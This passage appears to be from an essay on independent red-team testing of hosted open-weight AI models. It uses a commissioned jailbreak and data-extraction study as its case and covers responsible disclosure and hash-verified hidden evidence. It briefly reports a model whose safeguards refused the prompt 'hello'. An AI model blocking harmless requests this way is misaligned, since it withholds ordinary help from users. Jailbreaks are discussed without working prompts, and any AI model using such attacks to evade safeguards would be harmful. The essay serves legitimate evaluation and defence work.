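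Results on harmless prompts matter most when the tester recommends filters. A firm that reports only how many attacks succeed shows the benefit of filtering but not how often filters block harmless prompts. Ubicloud acknowledges this problem, noting that Claude Fable 5 at first had such strict safeguards that it refused the prompt "hello". But Superagent didn't measure over-blocking, so its study can't show whether the guardrails it recommends would be worth having.

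Readers also need to know who could change or delay the report. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that too much developer control over an evaluator's access, notes or records can undermine the assessment's independence. The same concern applies to a host that commissions a test. Ubicloud did not state whether Superagent could publish an unfavourable result without Ubicloud's approval, which would have helped readers judge the arrangement.

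AI tools can also create a conflict of interest. Ubicloud discloses that Claude Opus 4.8 helped run and write the study in which it came first. A different model, GLM-5.2, carried out the adaptive attacks, which reduces the concern. But the study doesn't make clear whether Claude helped decide which successes to confirm. A list of each model's tasks would settle that.

Disclosing a tester's financial interest does not remove it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) therefore considers how to separate who pays from who evaluates. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which would make testers less dependent on any one company. For hosted open-weight models, the cloud platforms would probably have to contribute too, since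 their filters and settings also need testing.

### Whom to tell about a flaw

A tester who finds a serious weakness should first check whether it is in the weights or in one host's service. If an attack works on the downloaded weights, the tester should tell the developer, which can train the next version to resist it, and the hosts, which can add a filter in the meantime. If the attack works on only one endpoint and fails on the local copy, the tester should tell that host first, since the cause is probably something the host changed. When the tester can't tell where the weakness is, it is safest to inform both the developer and the host.

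If the museum's platform blocks an attack that works on the unfiltered model, the museum's assistant passes the test even though the model has a flaw. The museum is protected for now, but another customer may run the same model without a filter, so the tester should still report the weakness to the developer.

When a host adds a filter, the filter protects only that host's endpoints. Other hosts and people running the model themselves still have the original weakness. The developer can't repair copies already downloaded, which is a drawback of the "permanent copy" of the weights that F5 Labs lists among the advantages of open-weight models. A corrected version helps only those who install it. Any claim that a flaw has been fixed should therefore name the endpoints or versions the tester rechecked and give the dates.

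When someone finds a software flaw, they usually give the maker time to issue a fix and then publish the details. This approach has to change for open-weight models because some copies will remain vulnerable indefinitely, whereas one update to a closed model can protect every user at once. A working attack on an open-weight model may therefore still be dangerous after the developer and the main hosts have responded. A deadline is still useful for publishing that the flaw exists, how serious it is and which services it affects, because buyers can then add protection or change models.

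ISED recommends sending jailbreak methods securely to trusted parties, such as the developer or a government institute, and withholding from the public any details that could help an attacker. It also allows "system owners" to receive more detailed findings, and this category should include the host responsible for a filter.

### Evidence without working attacks

Withholding the attacks makes a report harder to check. ISED suggests describing how the tester built and validated the attack set, and possibly adding harmless synthetic examples. In data-extraction tests, the evidence can be harmless. Superagent planted invented access codes, so Ubicloud could print the text in which a model revealed one. But Ubicloud had to remove the dangerous parts of its jailbreak transcripts, so readers have to trust its description of what it removed.

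A tester can make the hidden evidence checkable with a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file. Changing even one character of the file produces a different string, and nobody can practically reconstruct the file from the string. The procedure has four steps:

1. The tester puts every attack, answer and verdict into one file, with a long random number that prevents outsiders from confirming guesses about the contents.
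2. The tester publishes the file's hash, along with a table giving each attack's number, broad category and outcome.
3. A government institute or second laboratory receives the file under a confidentiality agreement.
4. The reviewer computes the hash again, compares the file with the published table, and checks a random sample of the verdicts.

The hash shows only that the tester hasn't changed the file since publication. The sample shows whether the verdicts are sound. Superagent confirmed 104 adaptive successes across the four models. Suppose a reviewer picks 30 of them at random and agrees with every verdict. If nine of the 104 were wrong, the chance of missing all nine would be

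$$\frac{\binom{95}{30}}{\binom{104}{30}} \approx 0.04$$

or 4 percent. The reviewer could therefore be fairly confident that no more than eight were wrong, without publishing a single attack. Checking for missed successes would require another sample, drawn from the attacks that the tester recorded as failures.

Sharing the file still requires the tester to trust the reviewer. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI began working with the nonprofit OpenMined in March 2026 on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. Such methods might eventually let a reviewer run a private attack set on an endpoint and confirm the counts without reading the attacks.
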